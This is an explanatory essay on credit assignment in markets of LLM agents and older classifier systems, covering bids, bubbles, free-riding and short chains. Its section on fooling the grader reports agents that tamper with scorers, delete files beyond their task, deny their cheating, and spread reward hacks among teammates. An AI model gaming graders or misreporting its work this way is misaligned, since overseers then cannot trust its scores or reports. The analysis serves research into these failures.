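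Xu and colleagues' design is more exposed to parasites because an agent bids a share of its future income and pays nothing up front. As long as rewards are never negative, an agent cannot lose by taking a turn and doing nothing. In the earlier example of three turns with winning bids of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and a final reward of 10, the middle agent keeps 3.2 whether or not it did anything. Without the middle turn, the first agent would have kept 4.8 instead of 2.88.

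Bids have a separate training signal, which comes from replaying a turn with the runner-up acting. This makes it harder for parasitic agents to survive, but when an idle agent is the only bidder, there is no runner-up, so the agent is never tested.

### Lazy agents in jointly trained teams

LLM teams are still rarely trained with auctions. A common alternative is to give every agent the same final reward. Like the four rules sharing 100, each agent is then rewarded regardless of what it did.

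Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found free-riding in one such team, ReMA. A meta-thinking agent plans the solution to a maths problem, and a reasoning agent carries out the steps. Both use the same model weights with different instructions. Zhang and colleagues measured a message's contribution by blocking the model's attention to it and recording how much the probabilities of the next message shifted.

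Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell toward zero. It often wrote nothing or only summarised what the planner had written. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from 75.0% to 74.4% after training. The drop is only three problems, but training should have raised the score. Across seven maths benchmarks, the trained team averaged 52.0%, compared with 55.1% for a single trained agent.

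Laziness went unpunished because the reward was shared. Zhang and colleagues trace the push toward laziness to the training formula, which divides each attempt's contribution by its number of turns. Suppose two attempts earn the same reward, one in two turns and the other in six. Each turn of the short attempt gets a weight of 1/2, and each turn of the long one gets 1/6. Training therefore favours the short attempt unless the long one's updates are at least three times as large before weighting. Early in training, exchanges with a lazy agent were shorter, so the weighting favoured them.

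An instruction to avoid trivial replies raised the MATH500 score to 75.6%, but the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training. Removing the division by turns also reduced the free-riding but did not eliminate it, so the formula caused only part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues got their best results by combining that change with credit for each message's measured influence and a reward for useful restarts, which raised the average across the seven benchmarks to 58.4%.

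Shared reward has a further problem in larger teams, because each agent's reward also depends on its teammates' luck. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) compares shared reward with an estimate of what the team would lose if one agent were absent. Before training, this estimate was 0.41 times as noisy as the shared reward in teams of three and 0.09 times as noisy in teams of nine. In the nine-agent teams, agents that learned from a removal-based signal beat those that learned from shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons, but in the three-agent teams a less noisy signal brought no improvement. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) also rewards each agent for its marginal contribution.

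But shared reward does not always produce free riders. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system that trains every agent on one collective signal, with no individual credit, and lets the agents learn their own roles. It cites earlier experiments with the video game StarCraft, in which agents with shared parameters and a single team reward did as well as agents with more elaborate credit schemes. Sharing parameters may help, since the same network then learns every role. But ReMA's two agents also shared their weights, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

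### Fooling the grader

An idle agent needs another agent to overpay, but the last agent to act can free-ride on the grader. The grader sets the payoff in all of these designs, and in both Economy of Minds and Gemp and colleagues' market, the last actor collects all of it.

Suppose a correct answer earns 10 and an honest agent is right half the time, so its turn is worth 5 on average. Another agent has a trick that gets past the grader 90% of the time, which makes the same turn worth 9. It can outbid every honest agent with a bid of 5.1 and gain an average of 3.9 per task. If several agents know the trick, they bid against one another until the price approaches 9. Most of the money then goes to the agent that acted just before, which now earns more for setting up a cheat than it did for setting up an honest answer.

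Under Xu and colleagues' formula, a cheating last agent with a bid of 0.8 keeps 2 of the 10 and passes 8 back. Training then reinforces the cheat and the steps that led to it.

An honest agent can earn less than a dishonest one even when the dishonest one uses no elaborate trick. In the News Market, one version of the agent that writes the final answer is told to reply that information is missing when the facts are incomplete. That reply presumably earns nothing, so an agent that ignored the instruction and guessed would earn at least as much.

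The proof that bids in Economy of Minds approach true value does not rule out parasitic agents, because it defines value as the money an agent can expect to collect. If the best-paid action is a cheat, bids approach the value of the cheat. How much this matters depends on the task. A maths problem with one correct number leaves little room for deception, while a program's score in a simulator or a grade for an open-ended scientific answer leaves more.

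Current models cheat on tasks at very different rates. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The tracker counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary as cheating. In one case, an agent assigned to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using.

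Asking agents whether they cheated is not a reliable check. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated and most would not admit it, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

### How a rare cheat could become common

Gray Swan tested agents outside any market. What follows is an inference from the payment rules of Economy of Minds, not an observed result.

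A low rate of cheating would offer little protection if wealth decides which agents survive. Suppose one new agent in a hundred has the trick in its prompt. If a training run creates 200 agents, the chance that at least one has it is about 87%. The entry rule guarantees that agent a first turn. If the incumbents bid 5, it bids 5.1, collects 9 on average and grows rich. The honest agents it displaces earn nothing in that situation and still pay rent. A new honest agent must outbid the cheat, at 5.2 for example, for a turn that is worth only 5 to it, so it goes bankrupt. The program also copies its richest agents, so the final rate of cheating depends mainly on whether a successful cheat ever appears, and much less on how often.

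For this to happen, the trick has to be heritable. An occasional lapse by the underlying model is not heritable in itself, because every agent runs on the same model. But the LLM that rewrites prompts draws on what successful agents did. Qi and colleagues describe one revision that came from a successful cosmology task, and another that added good behaviour from an agent's recent reasoning to its prompt. A lapse that earned a reward could enter a prompt in the same way and become a standing instruction. The rewriting model might detect the trick and leave it out, in which case it would not be inherited.

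In Gemp and colleagues' market, prompts stay fixed and agents don't reproduce, so a trick could not spread by copying. But an agent that already cheated could still win more turns as its bidding network learned how much those turns earned.

Cheating can also spread by imitation, without any selection. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents worked in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did. The habit carried over to new problems with an empty record, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had not.

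Bankruptcy would not necessarily stop this kind of spread, because a bankrupt agent's work can outlast the agent. In Cloudcast, each episode starts from the program that earlier agents left behind. Most of Vaid's agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. Rejection by an AI reviewer seems to have worked better, since 34% of agents cheated after such a rejection, about the same share as with an empty record.

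## Why did bids lose touch with value?

In the chain of A, B and C, every bid settled at 50, exactly the value of the payoff. In general, an auction needs bids that are close to value, because it gives the turn to the highest bidder and inaccurate bids can select the wrong agent. In Baum's first artificial economy, prices did come to match the future reward from using each agent.

Bids can drift above value for three unrelated reasons. The economy may create money, agents may rely on the next buyer to overpay, or the auction may select whichever bidder overestimates value the most. The results look the same, but fixing one cause leaves the other two in place. Bids can also be too low, as they were in one of the 2026 markets.

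### Money from nowhere

Suppose two rules keep triggering each other without ever reaching a payoff. Each has a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of it, so each pays 10 and receives 10 at every step, and their strengths stay the same. If an accounting flaw gives the seller 1.2 times what the buyer paid, each rule at first pays 10 and receives 12, and its strength grows by 2% per step. After 82 steps, its bid passes 50. The pair can then outbid a rule that leads to a payoff of 50, even though the pair has never earned anything from the environment.

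A flaw like this is easy to introduce. If a classifier system paid the full bid to each of two suppliers instead of splitting it between them, every such sale would pay out twice the amount of the bid. The subsidised second-price auction creates money by design.

Baum and Durdanovic found that the agents in their economy learned to exploit every source of free money. They also charged agents a small tax on the instructions they executed. When money drained out of the economy too fast, it collapsed into essentially random agents.

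Created money does not always inflate bids. Gemp and colleagues built a toy market in which agents translate a text through a series of languages for a final reward of $1. Under the subsidised rule, one agent with no rivals bid $0.88 and paid nothing, and the platform paid the seller the whole $0.88. The researchers put the turn's value at about $0.85, so the bid was nearly right. The program required each agent to bid its own estimate of a turn's value, so no agent could gain by exaggerating. The subsidy removes the limit on bids but does not by itself push them up.

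### The last holder pays

A market that conserves money can still have a speculative bubble, because most agents earn their income from the next agent's bid rather than from the payoff.

Suppose A, B, C and D take turns, in that order, on a task that pays 10 at the end. The first time, they bid 6, 9, 12 and 15. A pays 6 to the house and receives 9 from B. B receives 12 from C, and C receives 15 from D, so A, B and C each gain 3. D pays 15, collects the payoff of 10 and loses 5. The accounts of A, B and C show a profit and no sign that the price is wrong.

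Now let each agent bid whatever it received the time before.

| Repetition | A bids | B bids | C bids | D bids | Who loses 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | D |
| 2 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 10 | C |
| 3 | 12 | 15 | 10 | 10 | B |
| 4 | 15 | 10 | 10 | 10 | A |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Nobody |

The correction moves back one link per repetition, just as credit does. A's bid climbs to 15, two and a half times its starting value, before it falls to the correct value.

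This bubble ends because the same four agents meet in the same order and the task stops at the payoff. It could continue if new buyers kept arriving that had not yet lost money at the higher price. Conservation of money limits bids in Baum and Durdanovic's economy because no agent can bid more than its wealth, but an agent with a wealth of 500 can still bid 500 for a turn worth 10.

Bids can rise along a chain without there being a bubble. Baum and Durdanovic point out that a chain is stable only if, on average, each agent's bid is followed by a higher one, because otherwise agents go broke. They trained their economy on Blocks World, a puzzle about stacking coloured blocks to match a model. The gap between the first and last winning bids widened at about the time the economy began to solve problems well. A more useful test for a bubble is whether the last bid exceeds the payoff, as D's bid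 of 15 did.

Baum later studied agents that adjust their bids. Qi and colleagues summarise the finding as "adaptive bid rules can produce inflationary speculative bubbles", without saying how often this happens. Holland's bids are adaptive in this sense, because a rule's bid grows with its strength. When a buyer overpays a rule, that rule gains strength, bids more, and overpays in turn.

Like the agents in the table, the bidding networks in Gemp and colleagues' market learn from past resale prices, but the News Market limits each task to eight steps, so an inflated price cannot spread far. A bubble cannot form in Xu and colleagues' design because an agent pays only a share of what it later receives.

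### The highest of ten guesses

Suppose a turn is worth 0.5 to each of ten agents. Each agent bids its own estimate of that value, and the estimates are right on average, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest bid will average about 0.65, so the winner overpays by about 0.15 on average. Economists call this the winner's curse, and it happens here even though no agent has speculated and the economy has created no money.

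More bidders make the problem worse, because the highest estimate rises from an average of 0.56 with two bidders to 0.75 with a hundred. Charging the winner the second-highest bid helps only partly, because that bid still averages 0.60 with ten bidders.

In a chain, the errors add up. If the last turn sells for 0.65, the agents one step earlier are bidding for an income of 0.65, and the highest of their ten estimates averages 0.81. One step further back, the highest estimate averages 0.96, nearly double the true value.

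Experience should reduce the problem. If every agent averaged 25 outcomes before bidding, the errors would shrink to 0.02 and the overpayment to 0.03. However, an economy that keeps adding agents also keeps adding new errors. Agents also learn mostly from turns they win, so an agent whose estimate is too low may never correct it.

When all the bidders run on the same LLM, their errors are probably not independent. If all ten bidders shared three quarters of the error variance, the winner's excess over the average bid would fall by half, to about 0.08. But the shared error would raise or lower every bid together, and competition between the agents would not correct it.

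### Bids that never change

In Economy of Minds, the fixed entry bid worked better than LLM-written bids, wealth-proportional bids, and one constant bid for every agent. Qi and colleagues give no scores for these alternatives. Removing the auction altogether lowered performance on the finance questions by only 4.5 points, so the fixed entry bid's advantage over a decent alternative may be small.

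Two of the rejected rules could fail in different ways. If every agent bids 5, every auction is a tie and the winner is picked at random. Every agent before the last pays 5 and receives 5, so the last agent keeps all the profit and no credit reaches the earlier ones. Bids based on wealth do pass credit back, but wealth earned in one situation also raises an agent's bids in situations where it has no particular skill. For example, an agent that has earned 200 on algebra problems and bids a tenth of its wealth will offer 20 for a geometry turn worth 5.

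When bids are fixed, agents cannot raise them as the price rises. Under this rule, A, B and C in the table would have stayed at 6, 9 and 12 while D went bankrupt. But new agents can still push the price up, and existing agents cannot lower their bids when it falls. Once D has gone and the next buyer offers 10, C, still bidding 12, loses 2 every time it wins and eventually goes bankrupt too, however good its work is.

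The training program's reruns happen to limit such bubbles. After a bankruptcy, the program resets the survivors' wealth to what it was before the task, so they lose whatever the bankrupt agent paid them during that task but keep what it overpaid them on earlier ones.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

In full, Qi and colleagues' theorem about surviving bids states that, for a situation x,

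V*(x) − ε ≤ β(x) ≤ V*(x)

Here β(x) is the highest bid among agents that win in situation x infinitely often and never go bankrupt, V*(x) is the expected income of the best eligible agent, and ε is the largest amount by which a newcomer can outbid the incumbents. If the best agent's expected income is 6 and ε is 0.1, the top surviving bid ends up between 5.9 and 6.

The upper limit holds because an agent that bids more than its average income loses money on average and goes bankrupt after enough wins. The lower limit depends on new agents entering. While the top bid is more than ε too low, a good new agent can outbid everyone and still make a profit, and it has some chance of surviving permanently.

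A good agent's chance of never going bankrupt depends on its starting wealth. Suppose it bids 4 and receives 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average gain of 1. Ignoring rent, the proof's method guarantees it about an 81% chance of never going bankrupt if it starts with 20, but only about 34% if it starts with 5.

The theorem also requires the same situation to recur forever. An agent that bids 5.5 for a turn worth 5 loses 0.5 each time it wins, so if it starts with 20, it needs about 40 wins to go broke. The finance population trained on only 30 questions. Situations made of text also rarely repeat word for word. Each agent uses the same bid in every situation where it is eligible, so in practice the bid reflects an average over those situations.

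A more serious problem is the assumption that payoffs are stationary, meaning their distribution does not change over time. An agent's payoff here includes the next winner's bid, so the assumption requires later bids to have settled already, which rules out a bubble in advance.

The theorem assumes a steady supply of good newcomers, who push bids up toward value but also keep payoffs from being stationary. The entry rule guarantees each newcomer a turn at a new, higher price, which changes the income of the agent before it. This happens even if the grader's standards are stable. Without newcomers, stable standards should let the last bids in the chain settle, then the bids before them, and so on.

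Qi and colleagues' maths training breaks the assumption more directly, because the problems get harder during training. The trained population built on Llama-3.1-8B solved roughly 55 to 70% of test problems at the three easiest levels and about 20% at the hardest. If a correct solution pays 10, a last turn worth 6 early in training could be worth 2 by the end, but existing bids would not fall to match. This did not ruin the results. Training from easy to hard finished at 57%, compared with about 47% for the opposite order, which should have left the early bids too low.

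Good new agents also may not arrive. To create one, an LLM has to write a nearly optimal prompt, and the program admits new agents only while the population is below its maximum size. In one run on accelerator design, a task about using a specialised chip efficiently, two new agents, both descended from an agent that summarised earlier trials, went bankrupt. If no better agent arrives, the top bid can stay well below what the best possible agent would earn.

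Freezing the population after training creates another gap between bids and value. An agent that entered during the last few tasks may still have the highest bid in the situations where it bids, despite having almost no record of profit or loss. If so, it will win those turns throughout the test.

### Can a model price its own work?

An agent in Economy of Minds never has to estimate what a turn is worth. In *MarketBench*, Andrey Fradkin and Rohit Krishnan tested whether LLMs could make such estimates. They used 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from open-source Python projects, each with tests that show whether a fix works. Six models read each issue and, before attempting it, forecast their chance of solving it and how many tokens they would need.

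| Model | Forecast success | Actual success | Forecast tokens | Actual tokens | Auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 | 28.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 | 29.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 | 5.3% |
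| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 | 21.6% |

Only the two Claude models predicted their success better than they would have by stating their own average success rate for every task. All six models underestimated their token use, Gemini by a factor of 31. *MarketBench* gives the median ratio of forecast to actual tokens as 0.02 in one place and 0.19 in another, and the figures in the table fit 0.19 much better.

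The wording of the prompt may explain some of the error. It referred to "one attempt" and did not describe the tools, but in the actual runs the models could use a command line, run tests and revise their work over many turns. A model that based its forecast on writing a single reply would predict too few tokens, and perhaps too little success. The models also date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

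The last column comes from a simulated procurement auction, in which the lowest price wins, so an overconfident model asks for too little instead of bidding too much. Each model faced a secret maximum price drawn at random between $0 and $1, and it won if it asked for less. A formula turned its forecasts into a break-even price:

price = (token cost + $2 × (1 − p)) / p

where p is the stated chance of success and $2 is the penalty for failure. With a token cost of 5 cents, a stated chance of 90% gives a price of 28 cents, and 80% gives 56 cents. Below about 68%, the price exceeds $1 and the model can never win.

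This explains why, in the table, Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%, even though both solved the same share of the tasks. GPT-5.2 earned 0.6 cents per task, but would have earned 38.5 cents if it had known which tasks it could solve.

Gemini earned the most, at 30.3 cents per task, but that figure is hard to reconcile with the rules. About a fifth of its attempts failed, so penalties alone should have taken around 33 of its roughly 39 cents of revenue per task. The win rates are therefore more reliable evidence than the profits.

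Fradkin and Krishnan then added each model's record on the other tasks to its prompt. For one task, the prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 included the fact that it had solved 81.5% of the others while forecasting 76.6%, and had used 2.4 times as many tokens as it expected. Across the six models, the average forecast rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual success rate of 79.0%. But the forecasts still didn't identify which tasks the models would fail. They were slightly less accurate than forecasting the average success rate every time, and mean profit fell from 8.5 to 8.2 cents.

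Fradkin and Krishnan also had the models bid for 50 of the tasks in a working system. In each attempt, a model submitted one patch without feedback from tests. If the patch failed, the system gave the task to a different model.

| How the system chose a model | Tasks solved, of 50 |
|---|---|
| Always GPT-5.2 | 24 |
| Bidding, first run | 29 |
| Bidding, second run | 23 |
| A central LLM assigned the work | 27 |
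| Bidding, with each model's record in its prompt | 28 |

The two ordinary bidding runs differ by six tasks, and no two rows in the table differ by more, so the comparison cannot show whether bidding beats a central router. Fradkin and Krishnan attribute the drop in the second run mainly to Gemini, which bid aggressively, won more of the work and did it badly. This resembles the winner's curse, except that the same bidder repeatedly makes the largest error and so keeps winning.

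### Bids that fell too low

Gemp and colleagues' bidding networks do not depend on a model's self-knowledge, but when trained with the PPO algorithm, they learned to bid too far below value.

Suppose a turn is worth 10 cents. Early in training, an agent offers 5, wins and keeps 5. PPO compares each new result with a running average of past profits, which is now about 5. Later, the best rival bids 7. If the agent bids 6.5, it loses the auction and earns nothing, which is 5 below average. If it bids 8, it wins and keeps 2, which is 3 below average. The update therefore makes even the winning bid less likely. Each new result counts for only 1% of the average, so the average takes about 69 updates to move halfway to a new level.

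Gemp and colleagues conclude that this makes PPO systematically underbid as competition increases. Their explanation seems incomplete, because a low bid that loses also scores 5 below average, so training should discourage it more strongly than the winning bid of 8. Mirror descent avoids the problem because it responds only to wins and losses and doesn't compare them with past profits.

In the News Market, PPO reached 40.0% and mirror descent reached 73.4%. The PPO agents took an average of 1.85 steps per question, compared with 3.12 for the mirror descent agents. One step is the final answer, so the PPO agents made less than one search on average for questions that require following a trail between publishers. Presumably the agents that search bid too little, so the agent that writes the answer won the turn too early.

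PPO does not fail on every task, since it also trained the bidders that reached 74.8% on Omni-MATH. Bidding too little for further work could lower the score much less there, because a single attempt with no revision already scored 69.2%.

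## Why did chains stay short?

A bid that is too low does the most damage to the agents furthest from the payoff, because their income is another agent's bid. In the chain of A, B and C, A earns only what B offers, and B can offer only what it gets from C.

Delay and loss of credit both limit chain length. As the chain grows, credit takes longer to reach the early rules, and any charge at each link reduces the amount that arrives. Running the chain more often makes up for the delay, but it doesn't recover the lost credit.

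### Credit arrives late

Suppose every rule bids a fraction k of its strength, with k = 0.1 as in the three-rule chain. Each time the chain runs, C closes a tenth of the distance to its final strength of 500, and B closes a tenth of the distance to C's current strength. Because C's strength is still rising, B lags behind C, and A lags behind B in the same way.

If all the rules start with equal strength, we can calculate the delay exactly. Let n be the number of links from a rule to the payoff, with C at n = 1. After t repetitions, the remaining fraction of the gap between the rule's starting and final strength equals the probability of getting fewer than n successes in t independent tries, each with success probability k. A success takes 1/k tries on average, so each link adds about 1/k repetitions to the delay, and a rule n links from the payoff is roughly halfway to its final strength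 after n/k repetitions.

With k = 0.1, the tenth rule from the payoff passes half its final strength gain on repetition 97 and reaches nine tenths of it after about 140. After 20 repetitions, C has reached about 450, while the tenth rule is still near 100. A genetic algorithm run at that point might replace the tenth rule because its strength is low, although the payoff depends on it as much as on C.

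Larger bids pass strength back along the chain faster. When each rule bids half its strength (k = 0.5), the tenth rule is halfway to its final strength after 19 repetitions. But each rule then also loses half its strength whenever a payoff fails to arrive, so its bid mostly reflects the last few results.

The delay matters more when payoffs change. Suppose the payoff rises and falls smoothly between 40 and 60 over a cycle of 20 repetitions. With k = 0.1, C's bid moves up and down by about 3 around its average of 50, B's by about 1 and A's by about 0.3. Ten links back, the bid hardly moves. Smith also predicts that changing price signals weaken drastically along a chain, and attributes this to all the rules having the same attitude to risk.

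### Some of it never arrives

If no strength is lost as the payoff passes back along a chain, the only problem is how long it takes to reach the first rule. Grefenstette (1988) proved in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms* that all the rules in a chain have the same strength at equilibrium, however long the chain is. But many classifier systems also taxed their rules, which removed some strength along the way.

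Suppose each rule pays a tax of τ = 0.01, or 1% of its strength, per repetition. Its strength stops changing when

income = (k + τ) × strength.

A rule bids k × its strength, so it passes on k/(k + τ) of its income. With k = 0.1 and τ = 0.01, that is 10/11, or about 91%. The last rule in the chain bids 91% of the payoff, and the rule before it bids 91% of that. The tenth rule back from the payoff bids only 39% of the payoff, and the thirtieth would bid less than 6%.

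How often the program charges the tax also matters. If it charged 1% at every time step, and one repetition took ten steps, each rule would pay the tax about ten times for every bid it made. The rule would then pass on only about half its income, and the tenth rule would bid about 0.1% of the payoff.

Some designers deliberately added a discount, which reduces each payment as it moves back along the chain. Short routes then earn more than long ones, a preference that Wilson's ANIMAT had lacked. But when a long route is unavoidable, the discount leaves its early rules with very little.

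*Adding Temporary Memory to ZCS* (Cliff and Ross, 1995) quotes Wilson and Goldberg's 1989 review, which described chains as "quite fragile". Early rules tended to be weaker no matter how often the sequence ran, so delay could not fully explain their weakness. The review suggested two other causes. Early rules are more likely to have their chain break off before the payoff, and late rules receive credit more often because they belong to many sequences.

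A lower bid is correct in the first case. If each step of a ten-step chain succeeds 95% of the time, the opening move leads to the payoff only about 60% of the time, so the rule that makes it should bid less. But a genetic algorithm that compares strengths across the whole population cannot distinguish a bad rule from one that acts early in a chain.

### Eight steps down a grid

Grefenstette tested the obvious alternative of waiting for a reward and then crediting every rule that had fired since the previous one. Each rule pays one bid and receives the fraction k of the reward. In the three-rule chain, with a reward of 500 and k = 0.1, the strengths of A, B and C would all rise from 100 to 140 and then to 176, as C's does under the bucket brigade. No rule has to wait for the next rule in the chain to gain strength first. The method is a variant of the log that CS-1 kept.

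The test was a grid of 9 rows and 32 columns. The program started each episode in the top row and took eight steps down, moving left, straight or right on each. Rewards in the bottom row ranged from 0 to 1,000, with the high values in two clusters. From the top left corner, the program had to move right on at least seven of the eight steps to reach a maximum, so it could no longer reach one after two early mistakes.

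| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Random moves | 250 |
| Classifier system with the bucket brigade | 468 |
| Classifier system with whole-episode credit | 632 |
| Evolving complete lists of rules | 724 |
| Complete lists, plus whole-episode credit | 791 |
| RUDI: complete lists, plus both kinds of credit | 943 |
| Best possible | 1,000 |

The bucket brigade achieved 29% of the possible improvement over random moves, and whole-episode credit achieved 51%. These are averages of five runs, and Grefenstette warned that the results depended on settings such as the bid fraction, which researchers had little experience tuning.

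RUDI, the best system, used whole-episode credit to decide which rule acted and the bucket brigade's strengths to identify which rules belonged together. Rules in the same chain tend toward the same strength, so RUDI sorted its lists by these strengths to make a chain more likely to pass intact to the next generation.

In a smaller example, the bucket brigade also went wrong over only three steps, even after 1,000 episodes with the genetic algorithm switched off. One overgeneral rule fired in two states and led to a reward of 1,000 from one and nothing from the other, but it paid its supplier the same bid in both. A supplier that always led to the worthless state therefore reached a strength of 644, while a competing rule that led to a certain reward of 300 settled at 300. The program kept choosing the first supplier and averaged 526 out of a possible 650. With whole-episode credit, that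 supplier's strength fell to 4 and the average reward was 628.

Whole-episode credit has its own drawbacks. The program must record which rules have fired, and the method may not suit systems in which several chains run at once. The credit each rule gets also depends on where episodes end. If a small reward for capturing a piece ended the episode in a chess program, the opening moves would get credit for the capture and none for the eventual win.

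### Fourteen cells of corridor

Cliff and Ross found their limit by accident while working with ZCS, a stripped-down classifier system that Wilson published in 1994. ZCS guided a simulated animal that sensed the eight cells around it and moved to one of them. The rules that recommended the chosen action shared the costs and income, and after a discount, the previous group of rules received 71% of each payment.

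As a simple control, Cliff and Ross built a winding corridor of 18 cells with food at one end. Each cell's surroundings were unique, and only one move from each cell led toward the food. They expected this to be trivial, but ZCS could not learn it reliably. They then shortened the corridor and did ten runs of 10,000 trials at each length.

| Cells in the corridor | Best possible average, in steps | Result |
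|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.5 | Near the best possible |
| 9 | 5 | Temporary lapses |
| 10 | 5.5 | One lapse almost back to the untrained level |
| 12 | 6.5 | Worst lapses longer than a random walk |
| 13 | 7 | Lapses begin to merge into long bad periods |
| 14 | 7.5 | Average rarely close to the best possible |

The system found good solutions in the longer corridors but then lost them. Late in training in one run with 13 cells, it did worse than random movement for about 500 trials in a row.

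Each trial in the 14-cell corridor began in a random cell, so the animal always passed the cell next to the food but visited the far end in only one trial in 14. After 13 discounts, a rule at the far end received about 1.2% of the reward. Rules near the food grew strong and bred, and their offspring replaced the weak rules at the far end.

When a distant cell had no rule left, the program created one with a random action, which was wrong seven times out of eight. The animal repeated the wrong move until the new rule had lost most of its strength. Overgeneral rules from near the food also matched distant cells, and they prolonged the breakdowns even more.

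A rule early in the chain that earns only 1% of the reward can still beat its rivals in its own cell if they earn less. Early rules were harmed by having to compete for a place in the population with rules that earned 85 times as much. Economy of Minds has a similar weakness because it copies its richest agents regardless of where in the chain they act.

### Did bridging rules help?

Holland's remedy for delay was a bridging rule, such as "going home", that stays active for the whole plan. By his payment rules, this should work well for the rule that starts the plan. In a chain of twenty, the bridge puts the starter two links from the payoff, so its income through the bridge reaches half its final level after 17 repetitions instead of 197. With the 1% tax, the starter would bid 83% of the bridge's share of the payoff, whereas only 15% of a payoff gets through twenty ordinary links.

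The rules in the middle gain nothing from the bridge unless they also supply it. Credit still passes back to them one link at a time, and there is less of it because the last rule now shares the payoff with the bridge.

Riolo's *Bucket Brigade Performance* (1987) studied long sequences of rules. Grefenstette cites it as evidence that classifier systems struggled with chains about as long as his own eight steps unless they had specially designed bridging rules. Holland was therefore right that a bridge could carry credit. But whoever designs a bridge has to know where a useful plan starts and ends, which is much of what the program was supposed to learn. Baum and Durdanovic's later economy did produce long solutions, but it had different rules of ownership.

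### Every seller keeps a margin

Credit can shrink in an agent market even without a tax. In the first-price auction that Gemp and colleagues use, agents bid below their valuation (the expected resale price minus their running cost) to keep a profit, which has the same effect. If every agent bids 90% of its valuation, ten links pass back 35% of the reward, before any costs.

Costs make this worse. Suppose a task pays $1 and each step costs 2 cents to run. Ten links from the reward, a turn is worth 80 cents, but the agent bids only 23. Eighteen links back, an agent would receive less than 2 cents, so it would lose money by acting. An eighteen-step task would therefore go undone, although completing it would yield 64 cents after costs.

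| What happens at each link | Left after 3 links | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount of 0.95 | 86% | 60% | 36% |
| Bid fraction 0.1, tax 0.01 | 75% | 39% | 15% |
| Bids shaded to 90% | 73% | 35% | 12% |
| Agents pass back 80% | 51% | 11% | 1% |
| Discount of 0.71, as in ZCS | 36% | 3% | 0.1% |

Economy of Minds should lose less of the payoff along a chain. When its convergence theorem applies, the top surviving bid is at most one increment below the agent's expected income, so each link loses at most one increment. These losses add up instead of multiplying, so with increments of 0.1, ten links lose at most 1 from a payoff of 10.

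Prices rise slowly under this design because only newcomers can raise them. If bids start at 5 and rise by 0.1 at a time, it takes about 50 successful newcomers for the price of a turn worth 10 to reach its value, and about 500 for a chain of ten such turns. The finance population had only 30 training questions.

### A chain with a single buyer

Shading depends on competition, and Gemp and colleagues tested what happens without competition. Their translation market is a small graph with languages as nodes and one-way translations as links, and the agents on each link bid to translate a text from one language to the next. The agents are simulated translators, not language models, and they base their bids on numerical codes for the task and the current language.

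The market had to find cheap routes. Direct translation from French to English cost 50 cents, but going through Spanish cost 2 cents in total. The cheapest route from French to Korean went through Spanish and English and cost 4 cents.

With one agent per link, many states had only one possible buyer, and that buyer had no reason to bid more than the minimum. Spanish had only one outgoing link. German had two, but only one was useful for any given task, so the agent on the other link bid nothing.

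In this situation, the subsidised second-price auction still paid sellers, but all the money came from the platform. Under the unsubsidised second-price rule, the buyer paid the seller nothing. Under the first-price rule, the buyer learned to cut its bid until the seller received almost nothing.

The failure then spread backward. The agents that translated from French to Spanish and from English to German could not cover their running costs and went bankrupt. The English-to-German agent's exit left the other buyer at the English node without a rival, so that buyer cut its bid too. Because every link cost something to run, the whole market eventually failed under both unsubsidised rules.

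The shares passed back multiply, so if one link passes back nothing, every agent before it receives nothing, however well the others compete. Length has little to do with this collapse, since even the French-to-Korean route has only three links.

Gemp and colleagues then added rivals whose costs differed from the original by up to 50%. With two agents per link, bids rose, money reached the early agents, and the market returned to the 4-cent route. But this worked only when the agents learned to bid by mirror descent or PPO.

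Two other methods needed more competition. Thompson sampling draws each bid at random around an estimate of the lowest winning bid, so an agent loses about half its auctions even when the estimate is correct. With only one rival, this often gave the turn to a worse agent and broke the chain. The other method calculated the most profitable bid from the same kind of estimate. It tended to bid too low and lose, and each loss reinforced its estimate, so it stopped exploring before it found a winning bid. With four agents per link, all the methods succeeded.

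### Is strong competition enough?

*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* measures welfare as the value of the winning agent, regardless of what it pays. By this measure, shading does no harm if every bidder shades by the same proportion, because the best agent still wins. Welfare is lost only when a better agent shades so much more than a worse one that the worse one wins.

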